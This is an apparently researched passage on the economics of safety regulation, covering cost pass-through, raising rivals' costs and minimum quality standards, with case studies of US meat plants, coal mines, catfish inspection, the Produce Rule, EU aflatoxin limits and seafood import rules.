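A small firm that gets no discount, exemption or grant can still try to recover its compliance cost from customers. How much it recovers depends largely on what the same rule costs its competitors. If small firms cannot recover enough, some close and larger firms take over their sales. Critics therefore often suspect large firms of backing safety rules to get rid of competitors, and now accuse large AI developers of the same thing.

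### How a cost reaches the price

Economists call the share of a cost that ends up in the price pass-through. Suppose large plants sell plain smoked sausage for $2.00 a pound, which just covers their costs and a normal return on investment. They compete with each other and can expand without their costs per pound rising. Small plants sell a local version for 30 cents more, and their customers would switch to the plain kind if the difference grew. A new rule then adds 1 cent a pound to the large plants' costs and 4 cents to the small plants' costs. (All figures are invented.)

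Competition keeps the large plants' price at their cost, so the price rises to $2.01. The small plants can then charge $2.31 instead of $2.30. The table shows what happens to three small plants that each make 400,000 pounds a year.

| Small plant | Cost per pound before | Yearly profit before | Cost per pound after | Yearly profit after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $2.20 | $40,000 | $2.24 | $28,000 |
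| B | $2.25 | $20,000 | $2.29 | $8,000 |
| C | $2.28 | $8,000 | $2.32 | –$4,000 |

The large plants pass on all of their cost and the small plants a quarter of theirs. Plant C now loses money.

Whether plant C closes also depends on what it is worth. Muth, Karns and colleagues (2002), in *Exit of Meat Slaughter Plants During Implementation of the PR/HACCP Regulations*, write the owner's decision as an inequality. In simplified form, the owner closes if:

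profit this year < value if closed now − value if still open next year

A plant's value if closed includes what its land and machinery would sell for. The analyst discounts next year's value to today's money. Plant C may stay open if its owner expects compliance to get cheaper. Plant B, although profitable, may close if a developer wants the site.

One-off costs tend to bring closures forward to the deadline. An owner who expects to earn $8,000 a year will probably close rather than spend $150,000 on a refit. Once the owner has paid for the refit, closing won't recover the money, so the cost no longer affects the decision.

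### When a large firm gains

The large plants in the example win some of plant C's customers but make no extra profit, because each additional pound sells for only what it costs to produce. A large firm gains more if the rule raises the price by more than it raises the firm's own costs.

Oliver Williamson (1968) made an early version of this argument in *Wage Rates as a Barrier to Entry*. He discussed a lawsuit in which a small coal company accused the miners' union and the large mines of conspiring to drive small mines out. Large mines had more machinery and needed less labour per ton. If wages rise by $1 an hour, costs rise by 50 cents per ton at a mine that needs half an hour of work per ton, and by $1 at a mine that needs a full hour. A large mine could therefore profit from a wage increase even though it also had to pay the higher wage.

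Steven Salop and David Scheffman (1983) extended the argument to other costs in *Raising Rivals' Costs*. They considered a market with one dominant firm and many small ones. If the dominant firm keeps its output Q unchanged, a rule changes its profit by:

change in profit = Q × (rise in price − rise in its own average cost)

For example, a firm that sells 80 million pounds a year gains $800,000 if the rule raises the price by 3 cents a pound and its average cost by 2 cents, but loses $800,000 if the price rises by only 1 cent. Higher costs for competitors are therefore not enough to make the rule profitable for the firm.

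The size of the price rise depends on how much the small firms sell and how readily they and their customers respond. Let s be the small firms' share of the market, ε the percentage by which they cut output when their profit margin falls by 1% of the price, and η the percentage by which customers cut purchases when the price rises by 1%. If the dominant firm does not change its output, the fraction of the small firms' variable cost that reaches the price is:

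sε / (sε + η)

With s = 20%, ε = 2 and η = 0.5, the fraction is 44%. A rule that adds 4 cents to the small firms' variable cost then raises the price by about 1.8 cents, and the dominant firm gains if its own average cost rises by less than that. If the small firms have only 5% of the market, the price rises by about 0.7 cents. A dominant firm therefore has the most to gain while its small competitors still have a substantial share of the market. A fixed cost doesn't raise the price in this way until competitors close or decide not to enter.

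### When a standard strengthens competition

A safety standard can also make a market more competitive. *Minimum Quality Standards, Fixed Costs, and Competition* (Uri Ronnen, 1991) shows this with a model of two firms that choose the quality of their products and then their prices. Without a standard, one firm chooses high quality and the other low quality, because similar products would lead to a price war. A minimum standard forces the low-quality firm to improve. The other firm improves too, but by less, because quality is expensive. The products become more alike, so the firms compete harder on price.

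A simple version shows the effect. Buyers value one point of quality at anything from $0 to $1, spread evenly, and each buys at most one product. Quality has a fixed cost that rises with its square, and each additional unit costs nothing to make. If the qualities are H and L, the firms charge:

high-quality price = 2H(H − L) / (4H − L)

low-quality price = L(H − L) / (4H − L)

When the two firms' qualities are 10 and 2, they charge $4.21 and $0.42, and 79% of buyers purchase something. A minimum quality standard of 3 leads the high-quality firm to raise its quality to about 10.2 and cut its price to $3.89. The low-quality firm raises its price by 36%, to $0.57, but its product is 50% better. About 81% of buyers now purchase something, and every buyer is better off.

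This result requires both firms to stay open. In the example, the low-quality firm could not earn back its fixed costs under a standard of 4. If it closed, the remaining firm would charge about $5 and only half of consumers would buy anything. A standard slightly stricter than one that benefits consumers can therefore create a monopoly.

### Prices under the Produce Rule

Evidence on prices under the Produce Rule comes from a simulation by Ferrier, Zhen and Bovay (2023) in *Price and Welfare Effects of the Food Safety Modernization Act*. They took the forecast compliance costs for 18 fruits and 20 vegetables, estimated from supermarket sales how shoppers switch between these products, and calculated the prices at which supply would again equal demand.

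For apples, the rule adds 2.2% to growers' costs and the farm price rises by 1.25%. The farm price makes up about 24% of the retail price, so shoppers pay 0.3% more. Averages for all the crops are:

| | Fruit | Vegetables |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in farm price | 1.69% | 0.59% |
| Rise in retail price | 0.55% | 0.15% |
| Share of farm cost recovered through farm price | 77% | 50% |
| Growers' loss, as a share of farm revenue | 0.63% | 0.51% |
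| Growers' loss if only their own crop had to comply | 0.93% | 0.31% |

Growers recover much of their costs because the farm price is a small part of the retail price. Even a large rise in the farm price barely changes what shoppers pay, so shops buy nearly as much as before.

The last row shows that growers' losses also depend on how the rule affects other crops. Fruit growers lose less when every crop has to comply, because some shoppers switch to pears if apples cost more. Vegetable growers lose more, probably because shoppers often buy vegetables together, so a higher price for one reduces sales of another. A few groups benefit. Grape growers gain 0.67% of their revenue, or about $15 million, although their costs rise by 2.1%.

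Farms differ widely around these averages. Growers of every size benefit from the higher farm price, but the costs forecast in Bovay and colleagues' study range from 0.33% of sales for the largest farms to 6.8% for very small farms that must comply in full. Subtracting those costs from the average 1.69% rise in fruit prices leaves the largest farms with a gain of about 1.4% of sales and those very small farms with a loss of about 5%. The comparison is rough because the cost figures also cover vegetables, but it shows how large growers can gain from a rule without any of them controlling the price. Unlike the sausage plants, orchards cannot expand quickly, so competition does not immediately remove the gain.

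The simulated price rises may be too high in the short run because Ferrier and colleagues treat the whole compliance cost as a percentage taken off the price growers receive. This makes it a variable cost in the model, although much of the real cost is fixed. The vegetable results also depend heavily on the assumption that shops can replace produce with more labour or packaging. If they cannot, growers lose 0.23% of revenue instead of 0.51%.

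### Closures of meat plants

The 2002 study by Muth and colleagues, funded by the US Department of Agriculture, compared actual plant closures in the years before the meat rule with those in the years when plants had to adopt it. The table covers plants that slaughtered at least one animal a week under federal inspection.

| Plant size | Plants in 1993 | Plants in 1996 | Plants in 2000 | Closed 1993–1996 | Closed 1996–2000 |
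|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very small (under 10 staff or $2.5 million in sales) | 639 | 609 | 567 | 12.5% | 19.9% |
| Small (10 to 500 staff) | 274 | 247 | 221 | 16.4% | 17.0% |
| Large (over 500 staff) | 59 | 64 | 63 | 3.4% | 1.6% |

The percentages exaggerate the change because the first period lasted about three years and the second about four. The yearly closure rate rose from about 4.4% to 5.4% for very small plants and fell from about 5.8% to 4.6% for small plants. Between 1996 and 2000, 121 very small plants closed, whereas about 99 would have closed at the earlier rate. More very small plants also opened, 79 compared with 50 in the earlier period. The total number of plants fell by about 17 a year both before and during the introduction of the rule.

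Some of the plants counted as closed had stayed in business but switched to state inspection, or had given up slaughter but kept making sausages. On the other hand, a strong economy in the late 1990s may have kept some plants open that the rule would otherwise have closed.

Muth and colleagues then estimated how each plant's characteristics affected its chance of closing between 1996 and 2000, taking account of its age, local competition and wages. Very small plants were an estimated 35 percentage points more likely to close than large ones, and small plants 55 points more likely, but only one of the 64 large plants closed, so the size of these gaps means little. The comparison also does not isolate the rule's effect, because small plants had closed more often before it too.

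In a later study, *Did the Pathogen Reduction and Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points Regulation*, Muth, Wohlgenant and Karns (2007) found that very small and small meat plants were more likely to close during the rule's introduction than before it, and less likely to close afterwards. This pattern would be expected if the rule mostly brought forward the closure of weak plants. The rule had little effect on closures of small poultry plants during its introduction, though it may have affected them later.

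Higher costs per pound do not always lead to closures. *Explaining Plant Exit in the U.S. Meat and Poultry Industries* (Muth, Wohlgenant and colleagues, 2003) found that size made no difference to the chance of closing among about 4,300 plants that processed meat without slaughtering animals. Yet in the 2004 cost survey, small processors also paid several times as much per pound as large ones. They may have recovered these costs from customers willing to pay more for a speciality, while small slaughterhouses had to absorb them.

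Some of the slaughterhouses that closed may have lacked expertise rather than money. In 27 interviews, plant managers, officials and others told Muth and colleagues that the smallest plants had made fewer changes than large ones, and that these changes often added about an hour a day to the owner's work. They also said that many of the smallest plants had lost revenue because they stopped making seasonal or ethnic products to avoid writing separate plans for them.

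### Coal mines and factories

Williamson's industry later provided a test of whether safety rules can work the same way as wages. In 1966 Congress ended an exemption for coal mines with fewer than 15 workers underground, and in 1969 it passed a much stricter safety act. Henderson (1976), in *The Economics of Safety Legislation in Underground Coal Mining*, concluded that the 1966 changes closed many small mines but also reduced injuries somewhat. The 1969 act closed more small mines and raised the price of coal, but he found no effect on deaths. Most of the mines that closed after 1966 were non-union, which in his view helps explain why the miners' union and the large unionised mines lobbied for both laws.

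This is some of the clearest evidence for regulatory capture, in which an industry turns a rule to its own advantage. Neumann and Nelson also concluded, in *Safety regulation and firm size* (1982), that safety rules forced some small mines to close. They found that the 1969 act contributed to a fall in productivity. They also found that non-fatal accidents rose after 1970, so counting only deaths may overstate the act's benefits.

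The evidence on safety is mixed, though. *Underground Coal Mining Accidents and Government Enforcement of Safety Regulations* (1977) found that the inspectors appointed under the 1969 act reduced both deaths and injuries, while fines made almost no difference. Henderson compared death rates from 1970 to 1973 with rates predicted from earlier years. A moderate improvement could easily go undetected in four years of data, because a single disaster can change a year's figures.

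The method a rule prescribes may matter as much as its strictness. A mine can protect its workers from dust with masks or with engineering controls such as better ventilation, and large mines have an advantage in using engineering controls. Fuess and Loewenstein (1990), in *Further Analysis of the Theory of Economic Regulation*, found that the engineering controls drove out "smaller, less safe mines" and shifted production to larger ones. This is consistent both with the capture account, because large mines gained from the choice of method, and with a law that worked as intended, because the mines that closed were more dangerous.

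Closures can improve safety even if no surviving mine changes anything. Suppose small mines account for 10% of all working hours and have twice the death rate of large mines. If they close and the same work moves to large mines, the industry's death rate falls by about 9%. A study that measures only whether surviving mines became safer would miss this benefit.

In *Predation through Regulation*, Bartel and Thomas (1987) studied federal rules on workplace safety and pollution. They separated the direct cost of compliance from the indirect advantage a firm gains when the rules burden its competitors more. They concluded that the advantage could outweigh the cost, leaving some firms and their workers better off. Becker and colleagues' figures make this harder to believe for pollution rules as a whole, since small plants reported spending less per dollar of output than large ones.

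### Small butchers and the Chicago packers

The demand for meat inspection in the United States came partly from small firms. By the 1880s a few large Chicago companies were shipping refrigerated beef across the country at prices that local slaughterhouses could not match. Libecap (1992), in *The Rise of the Chicago Packers and the Origins of Meat Inspection and Antitrust*, argues that concern about the packers' power contributed to both the Meat Inspection Act of 1891 and the Sherman Act of 1890, the first federal law against monopolies. The slaughterhouses feared for their businesses, and farmers feared having only a few buyers for their cattle. Libecap found no evidence that beef was causing a major health problem at the time, according to a passage quoted in *Meat packing*, an entry in the libertarian encyclopedia Mises Wiki.

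The packers may still have gained from the laws that followed. The economist Patrick Newman, a fellow of the libertarian Mises Institute, argues that they lobbied to turn threatening bills into helpful ones. He says the acts of 1891 and 1906 gave them publicly funded inspection, which led to consolidation and higher prices. Both accounts can be true, since small firms can start a campaign for regulation and large firms can shape the result. But the packers owed much of their growth to refrigeration and were already displacing local slaughterhouses before 1891, so their later dominance of the market is weak evidence that inspection caused it.

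### Other explanations for large firms' support

Large firms may support a safety rule because they suffer when a competitor makes people ill. After an outbreak, shoppers often avoid a product from every supplier because they cannot tell which farm grew it. About 99% of California's leafy greens producers joined a common set of safety standards after the spinach outbreak of 2006. The Produce Marketing Association, a large American trade body, repeatedly lobbied for more funding for the Food and Drug Administration and for regulation under the 2011 act. Ferrier and colleagues think it did so because a general rule protects the reputation of growers who already take care and raises costs for less careful farms outside the association.

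There is little evidence on the value of reputation. Earlier research by Bovay, cited by Ferrier and colleagues, found no increase in wholesale demand for tomatoes from regions that had adopted similar standards. This suggests that buyers do not reward extra safety in normal times. The research does not establish whether the standards prevent losses in a crisis, which is probably the benefit growers care about most.

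A rule may also close mainly unsafe firms, as Fuess and Loewenstein found in mining. Buyers sometimes drive such firms out of business without a law. In data from before the 1996 meat rule, Ollinger and Mueller found that large slaughter plants and processors that neglected their cleaning and control tasks were more likely to close. They had expected large slaughter plants and processors to take more care because buyers can identify their products, whereas small slaughterhouses often sell generic meat that is mixed with other plants' meat. Regulation has more to add among these small slaughterhouses, because buyers can't easily tell which ones are careless.

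These explanations lead to different predictions:

| Explanation | What the data should show |
|---|---|
| Large firms use the rule against competitors | Prices rise by more than large firms' average costs; large firms resist cheaper methods that are equally safe |
| The rule removes unsafe producers | The firms that close had worse safety records than survivors of the same size |
| Consolidation was already under way | Small firms close just as fast before the rule, or in similar industries without one |
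| The rule protects the industry's reputation | Sales fall less after an outbreak than they did before the rule; careful small firms support it too |

Several of these can be true of the same rule. The timing of closures helps to separate some of them, but researchers have to follow the market for long enough, since the rise in concentration after the GDPR had mostly disappeared within a year. Share prices can also help. If investors expect a rule to hurt large firms less than their competitors, the large firms' shares should rise when the rule becomes more likely to pass, though they would also rise if investors expected fewer outbreaks.

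The best evidence would link individual firms' safety records to closures. The inspection service has collected both kinds of data for the American meat rule. Matching them would show whether the 121 very small plants that closed between 1996 and 2000 had neglected their cleaning and control tasks more often than the very small plants that stayed open.

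## Foreign producers and trade

A foreign producer can avoid a country's safety rule by no longer selling there. Whether it does so depends on its sales there and on several costs that domestic producers don't have.

### Why the same rule can cost a foreign producer more

The effect of a safety rule on a foreign producer depends more on the producer's sales in the regulated market than on its total size. In the earlier example, a rule costs each firm $50,000 a year plus 0.2% of sales, so a domestic firm with sales of $50 million pays 0.3%. A foreign firm of the same size that sells only $1 million of its output in that country pays $52,000, or 5.2% of its sales there. The firm can easily afford this, since $52,000 is about 0.1% of its total sales, but it will leave the market if its profit there before that cost is less than $52,000.

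An exporter must also follow its own country's rules, so it may have to keep two sets of records or run separate production lines. If the importing country does not accept its certificates, it pays for the same test twice. It may also have to pay someone in the importing country, such as the only representative under REACH, to take legal responsibility for its compliance.

Border officials may also hold a shipment while a laboratory tests it, and fresh food loses value every day it waits. A refusal costs far more. If an exporter loses the full value of a refused $80,000 container of frozen fish, a 5% refusal rate costs it an average of $4,000 per container shipped. An exporter that ships 100 containers a year can budget for about five refusals, but one that ships two a year could lose half its annual sales to a single refusal.

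The Food Safety Modernization Act requires most American food importers to check their foreign suppliers. An importer has to identify the hazards in each food, review the supplier's safety record, choose suitable checks and keep records. If a hazard could kill or seriously injure someone, the usual check is a yearly audit of the supplier. If an audit costs $3,000 (an invented figure), it adds 10% to the cost of buying $30,000 of mangoes from a small grower and 0.1% to the cost of buying $3 million of mangoes from a large one. The importer pays the auditor, but it can recover the money by offering the small grower a lower price, or avoid the cost by buying elsewhere.

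### Equivalence and mutual recognition

An importing country can assess a foreign government's inspection system instead of checking every foreign plant. The system is considered equivalent if it protects consumers as well as the importing country's own, even if its methods differ. FSIS, the US meat inspection service, requires a finding of equivalence before a country can export foods that FSIS regulates to the United States. FSIS also assesses matters other than safety, such as accurate labels, according to its *Siluriformes Self Reporting Tool* (2021), a model of the questionnaire that exporting countries fill in.

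Equivalence moves much of the fixed cost from firms to governments. One application covers every plant in the country, which helps small plants in countries with many exporters. It helps a good plant less in a country with few exporters, because the government may not think applying is worth the effort.

Under mutual recognition, governments accept either each other's tests or each other's rules. If they accept each other's tests, a laboratory in the exporting country can certify that a product meets the importing country's rules. The producer avoids a second test but may still have to redesign the product. If they accept each other's rules, as EU members do for many goods and as Australia and New Zealand do, a product that is legal in one country can generally be sold in the other without another test or a redesign. Accepting each other's rules works only between countries that trust each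 other's regulators, because otherwise producers could move to wherever the rules are weakest. AI developers that sell in several countries could also face repeated audits if each country required its own.

### What the World Trade Organization allows

Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) can set their own level of safety, but two agreements limit how they pursue it. The agreement on sanitary and phytosanitary measures covers food safety and the health of animals and plants. The agreement on technical barriers to trade covers most other product rules, such as those for toys and machinery.

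| | Food safety | Technical rules |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | The rule must rest on an assessment of the risk, though a country may act provisionally if evidence is lacking | The rule must serve a legitimate aim, such as safety or preventing deception |
| Burden on trade | No more than the chosen level of protection requires | No more than the aim requires, given the risks of not achieving it |
| Discrimination | No arbitrary or unjustified differences between countries | Imports must get treatment no less favourable than similar domestic goods |
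| Foreign systems | The importing country must accept them if the exporter objectively proves equal protection | The importing country must consider accepting them |

A food rule that treats domestic and foreign producers the same can therefore break the agreement if it has no scientific basis. Countries that follow international standards are largely safe from challenge. Most international food standards come from the Codex Alimentarius, a joint programme of two United Nations agencies. A country may set a stricter limit than Codex if it can justify the limit scientifically.

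Only governments can bring a case at the WTO, so an exporter has to persuade its own government to act. The WTO cannot repeal a national law. If a country loses and keeps its rule, the winning country may raise tariffs against it.

### American catfish inspection

American catfish farms, mostly in Mississippi and other southern states, compete with cheaper fish from Vietnam and elsewhere. Imports rose from about 2% of the US catfish market in 2002 to 23% in 2010, according to *Seafood Safety* (2012), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. In 2002 Congress reserved the name "catfish" for the family of fish that American farms mostly raise, so shops had to sell the main Vietnamese kind as basa, swai or tra.

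In 2008 Congress ordered that catfish inspection be moved from the FDA to the Department of Agriculture's Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS). The FDA required processors to follow hazard analysis and critical control point (HACCP) plans and inspected them periodically. In fiscal year 2011 it examined about 3.4% of imported seafood shipments and sent 0.7% to a laboratory. FSIS proposed to keep inspectors in domestic plants during processing and to admit catfish only from countries with equivalent inspection systems.

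The programme's effect on foreign producers depended on how it defined catfish. If it had covered only the American family, it would have applied to 79% of the catfish sold in 2010 and excluded the main Vietnamese fish. The final version covered the whole order of Siluriformes, which includes both. Vietnamese fish were therefore inspected as catfish, although shops could not legally sell them under that name.

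Exporting countries had to meet the new requirements in stages:

1. By 1 March 2016, they had to document that their laws let them regulate the farming and processing of fish, and that their plants would meet the FDA's existing requirements.
2. By 1 September 2017, FSIS wanted evidence that their inspection systems were equivalent to the American one. Countries that filed complete papers could keep exporting while FSIS made up its mind.
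3. FSIS then ruled on each country. It approved Vietnam in November 2019, in FSIS's *Eligibility of the Socialist Republic of Vietnam To Export Siluriformes Fish* (2019).
4. Approved countries face further checks. American auditors spent two weeks in Vietnam in August 2023, according to FSIS's *Final Report of an Audit Conducted of Vietnam* (2024).

The application is a fixed cost, so it costs the most per pound for countries that export little. Food Safety News' *Thailand's catfish inspections found to be equivalent to U.S* (2018) reported that Thailand shipped only 48,424 pounds of raw catfish to the United States between March 2016 and December 2017, or about 26,400 pounds a year. If its application cost $500,000 (an invented figure), spreading that over ten years would come to $50,000 a year, or about $1.90 per pound, ignoring interest. For a country that ships 100 million pounds a year,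 the same application would cost less than a tenth of a cent per pound. Thailand's application made sense only if it expected to export much more.

### The charge of protectionism

The domestic industry and its allies in Congress lobbied for the transfer because they expected stricter inspection to limit imports, according to Our Tupelo's *Mississippi is losing the catfish wars*. At a U.S. House of Representatives hearing (2016), one speaker compared the programme to American sugar policy, which they said existed mainly to create barriers to competition, and warned of a WTO case. In *Catfish driving a wedge between US and its trade partners* (Vecchi and Raley, 2014), two lawyers in Ho Chi Minh City said the plan strained relations with Vietnam and other Asian countries.

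The evidence of danger was weak. FSIS based its case on *Salmonella*, but GAO found that FSIS could cite only one outbreak, which had no clear link to catfish and happened before the FDA's 1997 seafood rules. According to GAO's *Seafood Safety* (2016), one study that FSIS cited put the hazard from *Salmonella* and other bacteria in catfish at practically zero. GAO advised Congress to consider repealing the transfer. The WTO's food safety agreement requires rules to be based on a risk assessment, so these findings would have helped any country that brought a case.

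Drug residues were a better argument for tighter checks. Fish farmers often use drugs to control infections, and some of these drugs leave residues that can cause cancer or allergic reactions. American inspectors refused 2,337 pounds of the Thai catfish, almost 5% of the total, because it contained furazolidone, an antibacterial drug. But the FDA could have tested more shipments for residues without a new inspection system for one kind of fish.

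American taxpayers paid for most of the programme. FSIS first estimated its cost at $14 million a year, with taxpayers paying about 98% and the industry the remaining $280,000 or so, according to Food Safety News' *GAO blasts moving catfish from FDA to USDA jurisdiction*. In 2015 FSIS cut its estimate of the government's cost to $2.6 million. Foreign producers or their governments had to pay for equivalent inspection.

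### What happened to catfish imports

Imports rose after FSIS took over catfish regulation in 2016. Before the change, *Changes To Catfish Regulations Could Stifle Imports, Increase Industry Costs*, a trade press article, had warned that imported catfish could disappear from American shops and restaurants within a year. Vietnamese exports to the United States were 27% higher in 2016 than in 2015, according to Towers, in *Pangasius*. By 2019, imports were almost 65,000 tons higher than in 2015, according to the Mississippi Center for Investigative Reporting's *Flood of Catfish Imports Continues Despite USDA Oversight*, which used federal fisheries data. Mississippi plants were processing 5 million pounds a month less than in 2015, and domestic prices had fallen.

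The increase was not steady. SeafoodNews' *Pangasius & Catfish Imports Down 40%; Two Different Stories*, an undated article, reports a steep fall in shipments from Vietnam and China. The 2019 figure shows that the rule failed to protect American farms as its supporters had hoped, but it doesn't prove that the rule had no effect, because nobody knows how much the United States would have imported without the rule. Some of the farms' decline began earlier, with domestic production falling by 29% between 2010 and 2011.

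Vietnamese processors had good reasons to comply. They got better prices in the United States than in Europe, according to an industry source in SeafoodSource's *Vietnamese pangasius processors gearing up for USDA inspection*. They were also used to obstacles such as US anti-dumping duties, which are tariffs on goods sold at unfairly low prices, and the deposit of up to $1 million that an exporter might have to pay. Vietnam had 60 plants cleared to export during the transition, according to Hai Quan Online's *Catfish exports now face tougher US inspections*, so it could spread the cost of its application across them.

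After FSIS proposed to approve Vietnam, China and Thailand in 2018, the National Fisheries Institute, a trade group for the American seafood industry, told its members that fish from the three countries could keep entering the United States indefinitely. It also expected opponents to try to block the decision, according to SeafoodSource's *Vietnam, China, Thailand in line for FSIS approval on inspection equivalence*. Equivalence may have ended up protecting these countries' exports, because opponents of imports could no longer argue that nobody had checked the countries' inspection systems.

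### Domestic and imported crops under the Produce Rule

The Produce Rule applies to American farms and to foreign farms that sell to the United States. *Food Safety Costs for Farms Vary Across Commodities* (Ferrier 2018) gives forecast costs by crop from the same research as the farm-size estimates. Among mainly domestic crops, the forecast cost of complying is about 0.4% of sales for celery and broccoli and about 3.0% for pears. It is about 3.5% for bananas and avocados, which are mainly imported.

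The estimates for bananas and avocados come from American farms, which grow these crops on a very small scale. On the same cost estimates, a foreign plantation with sales of $10 million would pay only about 0.4% of sales. The figures are therefore weak evidence that foreign growers bear the highest costs, even though they appear under the heading *Commodities primarily sourced domestically face the lowest compliance costs* (Ferrier 2018).

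The true cost for foreign growers could be higher or lower than that. Most of the forecast cost is for training and hygiene, and labor costs less in Guatemala than in California. But foreign growers may have to pay for importers' checks, and their local laboratories may lack the right tests. A large foreign grower that pays low wages could even gain from the rule, like the largest American farms.

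### European aflatoxin limits and African exports

Aflatoxins are poisons that moulds produce in crops such as peanuts and maize, and they can cause liver cancer. Otsuki, Wilson and Sewadeh (2001), in *A race to the top?*, forecast that new EU limits on aflatoxins would cut nine African countries' exports of cereals, nuts and dried fruit to Europe by 64%, or $670 million, compared with their level under international standards. The limits would prevent about 1.4 deaths per billion people a year, or about one death every two years in the EU, which then had roughly 380 million people.

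The forecast used a gravity model, which explains trade between two countries by their economic size, the distance between them and other influences. In simplified form:

ln(exports) = a + b × ln(aflatoxin limit) + effects of size, distance and so on

If b is 1, a limit that is 10% lower goes with exports that are about 10% lower. The EU's limit for the most dangerous aflatoxin in groundnuts for eating is 2 parts per billion, while the Codex limit is equivalent to about 10. Moving from the Codex limit to the EU's would therefore cut exports by about 80% if b is 1.

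The figures spread well beyond economics. A US government news service had already publicised an earlier version in *EU Food Safety Rule May Cost Africa $700 Million In Trade* (Kellerhals, 2000). Years later, the SciDev.Net article *Time for multiple sectors to fight aflatoxin in Africa* put Africa's yearly losses from rejected exports at $670 million. That number is probably the 2001 forecast, presented as a measured loss.

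Xiong and Beghin's *Does European aflatoxin regulation hurt groundnut exporters from Africa?* (2012) found no such loss for groundnuts after the limits took effect in 2002. It concluded that African supply limited exports more than the EU's rules did. An earlier version, *Aflatoxin Redux* (2010), extended the original data on nine African countries to 2006 and studied their trade with 14 European countries in edible groundnuts, groundnuts for processing, and groundnut oil.

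Xiong and Beghin also explained where the 2001 result may have come from. Otsuki and colleagues knew each European country's limit for only one year and assumed that it had applied throughout the 1990s. A country with a strict limit might import few African groundnuts for unrelated reasons, such as tastes or old trading ties, and the model would attribute the low imports to the limit. When Xiong and Beghin used a similar method, they got a similar result, with b close to 1 for edible groundnuts and for oil. When they allowed for lasting differences between importing countries, the effect was no longer statistically clear for any of the three products.

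The 2001 method also dropped every pair of countries that did not trade, although a strict limit might be why they didn't. About 88% of the possible trade flows in edible groundnuts were zero. Xiong and Beghin used several methods that include the zeros and found little sign that the limit stopped countries from trading at all.

Only four of the study's 36 estimates suggested that a stricter limit reduced trade, and two suggested that it increased trade. But all four unfavourable estimates concerned groundnut oil and implied large losses. Many of the other estimates were too imprecise to rule out a moderate loss. The study is therefore strong evidence against a collapse in groundnut exports, but weaker evidence that the limits did no harm. It also covers only groundnuts, whereas the $670 million figure included cereals and dried fruit.

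Xiong and Beghin find it most plausible that farming and storage problems kept exports low whatever the EU did. Earlier researchers had found that some African shipments broke even the looser Codex limits, so a stricter limit made no difference to those shipments. The exporters might gain more from drier storage than from a weaker European rule.

A stricter limit can also move sales from one exporting country to another. In a dissertation on peanuts, Agyekum modelled the cost of meeting tighter EU limits as a tax on imports. China gained in the model, while the United States and other exporters sold less at lower prices.

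### Seafood exporters after 1997

The FDA's HACCP rule for seafood applied to foreign processors as well as American ones. *Standards as Barriers Versus Standards as Catalysts* (Anders and Caswell, 2009) used a gravity model to compare US seafood imports from the 33 largest suppliers before and after the rule, with data from 1990 to 2004. It found that the rule reduced imports from developing countries as a group by an average of $46.1 million a year. Imports from rich countries rose, although only the increase in volume was statistically clear.

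The results for individual countries tell a different story. Counting the 15 largest suppliers in 1997 as large and the other 18 as small, their estimates divide as follows:

| Exporting countries | Gained by 2004 | Lost by 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Large, rich | 4 | 0 |
| Large, developing | 8 | 3 |
| Small, rich | 2 | 3 |
| Small, developing | 2 | 11 |

A country's size as an exporter mattered more than its income. Thailand, Chile and India gained, while Norway and Denmark lost. Developing countries did badly as a group mostly because more of them were small exporters. Fixed costs could explain this, since a country with a large fishing industry can spread the cost of laboratories, training and government inspectors over more fish.

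The size of the effects is much less certain. The estimate for all countries is statistically clear in two versions of the model but almost disappears in a third, which measures exporters' size differently and accounts for their region. Anders and Caswell also report that the rule reduced the value of imports by up to 0.59%, which is puzzling because the coefficient behind that figure, −0.598 in an equation for the logarithm of imports, would normally mean a fall of about 45%.

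The country estimates also add up to a gain of about $1.7 billion over 1997 levels, although the combined estimate shows a loss. This is probably partly because the combined model gives every country equal weight, so a large percentage loss in Guyana counts as much as an equal percentage gain in Canada.

The rule began everywhere at the same time, so the model identifies it only by its date. The estimate can therefore include the effects of anything else that changed a country's exports after 1997. For example, Chile's estimated gain of 73% coincided with rapid growth in its salmon farming. Large exporters may have gained because they were already growing, and the study cannot fully separate that growth from the effect of the rule.

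The estimated loss for developing countries was about the same over the full period as in the first two years of the rule. It should have shrunk if these countries had only needed time to adapt. An earlier study that Anders and Caswell cite found that fish processors in Brazil took between two months and five years to comply.

### When a standard increases trade

A safety standard can increase trade if buyers are willing to pay for the assurance. Shoppers can't see drug residues in a fillet, so they may pay little for any imported fish if some of it is unsafe. A trusted inspection system lets careful exporters charge more. Suppose the standard raises the price of an exporter's fish by p per pound and its variable cost by c, and costs F a year in fixed costs. The exporter gains if it sells more than:

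F / (p − c)

If a standard adds fixed costs of $200,000 a year and other costs of 4 cents a pound, and raises the price by 10 cents a pound, an exporter breaks even at about 3.3 million pounds a year. Larger exporters gain from the standard and smaller ones lose, the same pattern Anders and Caswell found among countries. If the price increase is smaller than the added cost per pound, every exporter loses.

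American catfish farms lobbied for federal inspection, but it may have helped their foreign competitors by raising the price of imported catfish. The average value of these imports rose after the Food Safety and Inspection Service took over inspection, according to the Mississippi Center for Investigative Reporting, which links the increase to the Department of Agriculture's label. The evidence is thin, because average prices also change when exporters ship different products.

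A common standard can also replace many national ones. Before 2002, limits on the most dangerous aflatoxin in groundnuts ranged from 1 to 25 parts per billion among the European countries in Xiong and Beghin's data. An exporter selling to all of them had to meet the strictest limit or sort its crop by destination. A single limit of 2 parts per billion now applies, which has made access easier in the countries that had the strictest limits and harder in most of the others.

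Suppose an exporter sells in ten countries, each of which requires its own approval at $8,000 a year. Replacing these with a common approval at $20,000 a year would save the exporter $60,000 a year. An exporter that sells in only one of the ten would pay $12,000 more. Harmonisation therefore favours exporters with many markets, even if the new standard is no stricter than the old ones.

### Countries, firms and workers

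A new standard can drive most of a country's exporters out of the market even as the country's total exports rise. Suppose a country has 100 exporters, and the 60 smallest account for a fifth of its exports. If the standard drives out all 60 and the other 40 increase their sales by 30%, total exports rise by 4%. Someone looking only at total exports would see growth and miss the loss of the smaller firms.

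*Product Standards and Margins of Trade* (Fontagné, Orefice, Piermartini and Rocha, 2015) examines how individual French exporters were affected by food safety and animal and plant health rules that other governments had complained about at the WTO. French firms were less likely to sell in a market with such a rule, and those that still sold there sold less. Both effects were smaller for larger firms. Because governments tend to complain about the most troublesome rules, an ordinary standard probably has a smaller effect.

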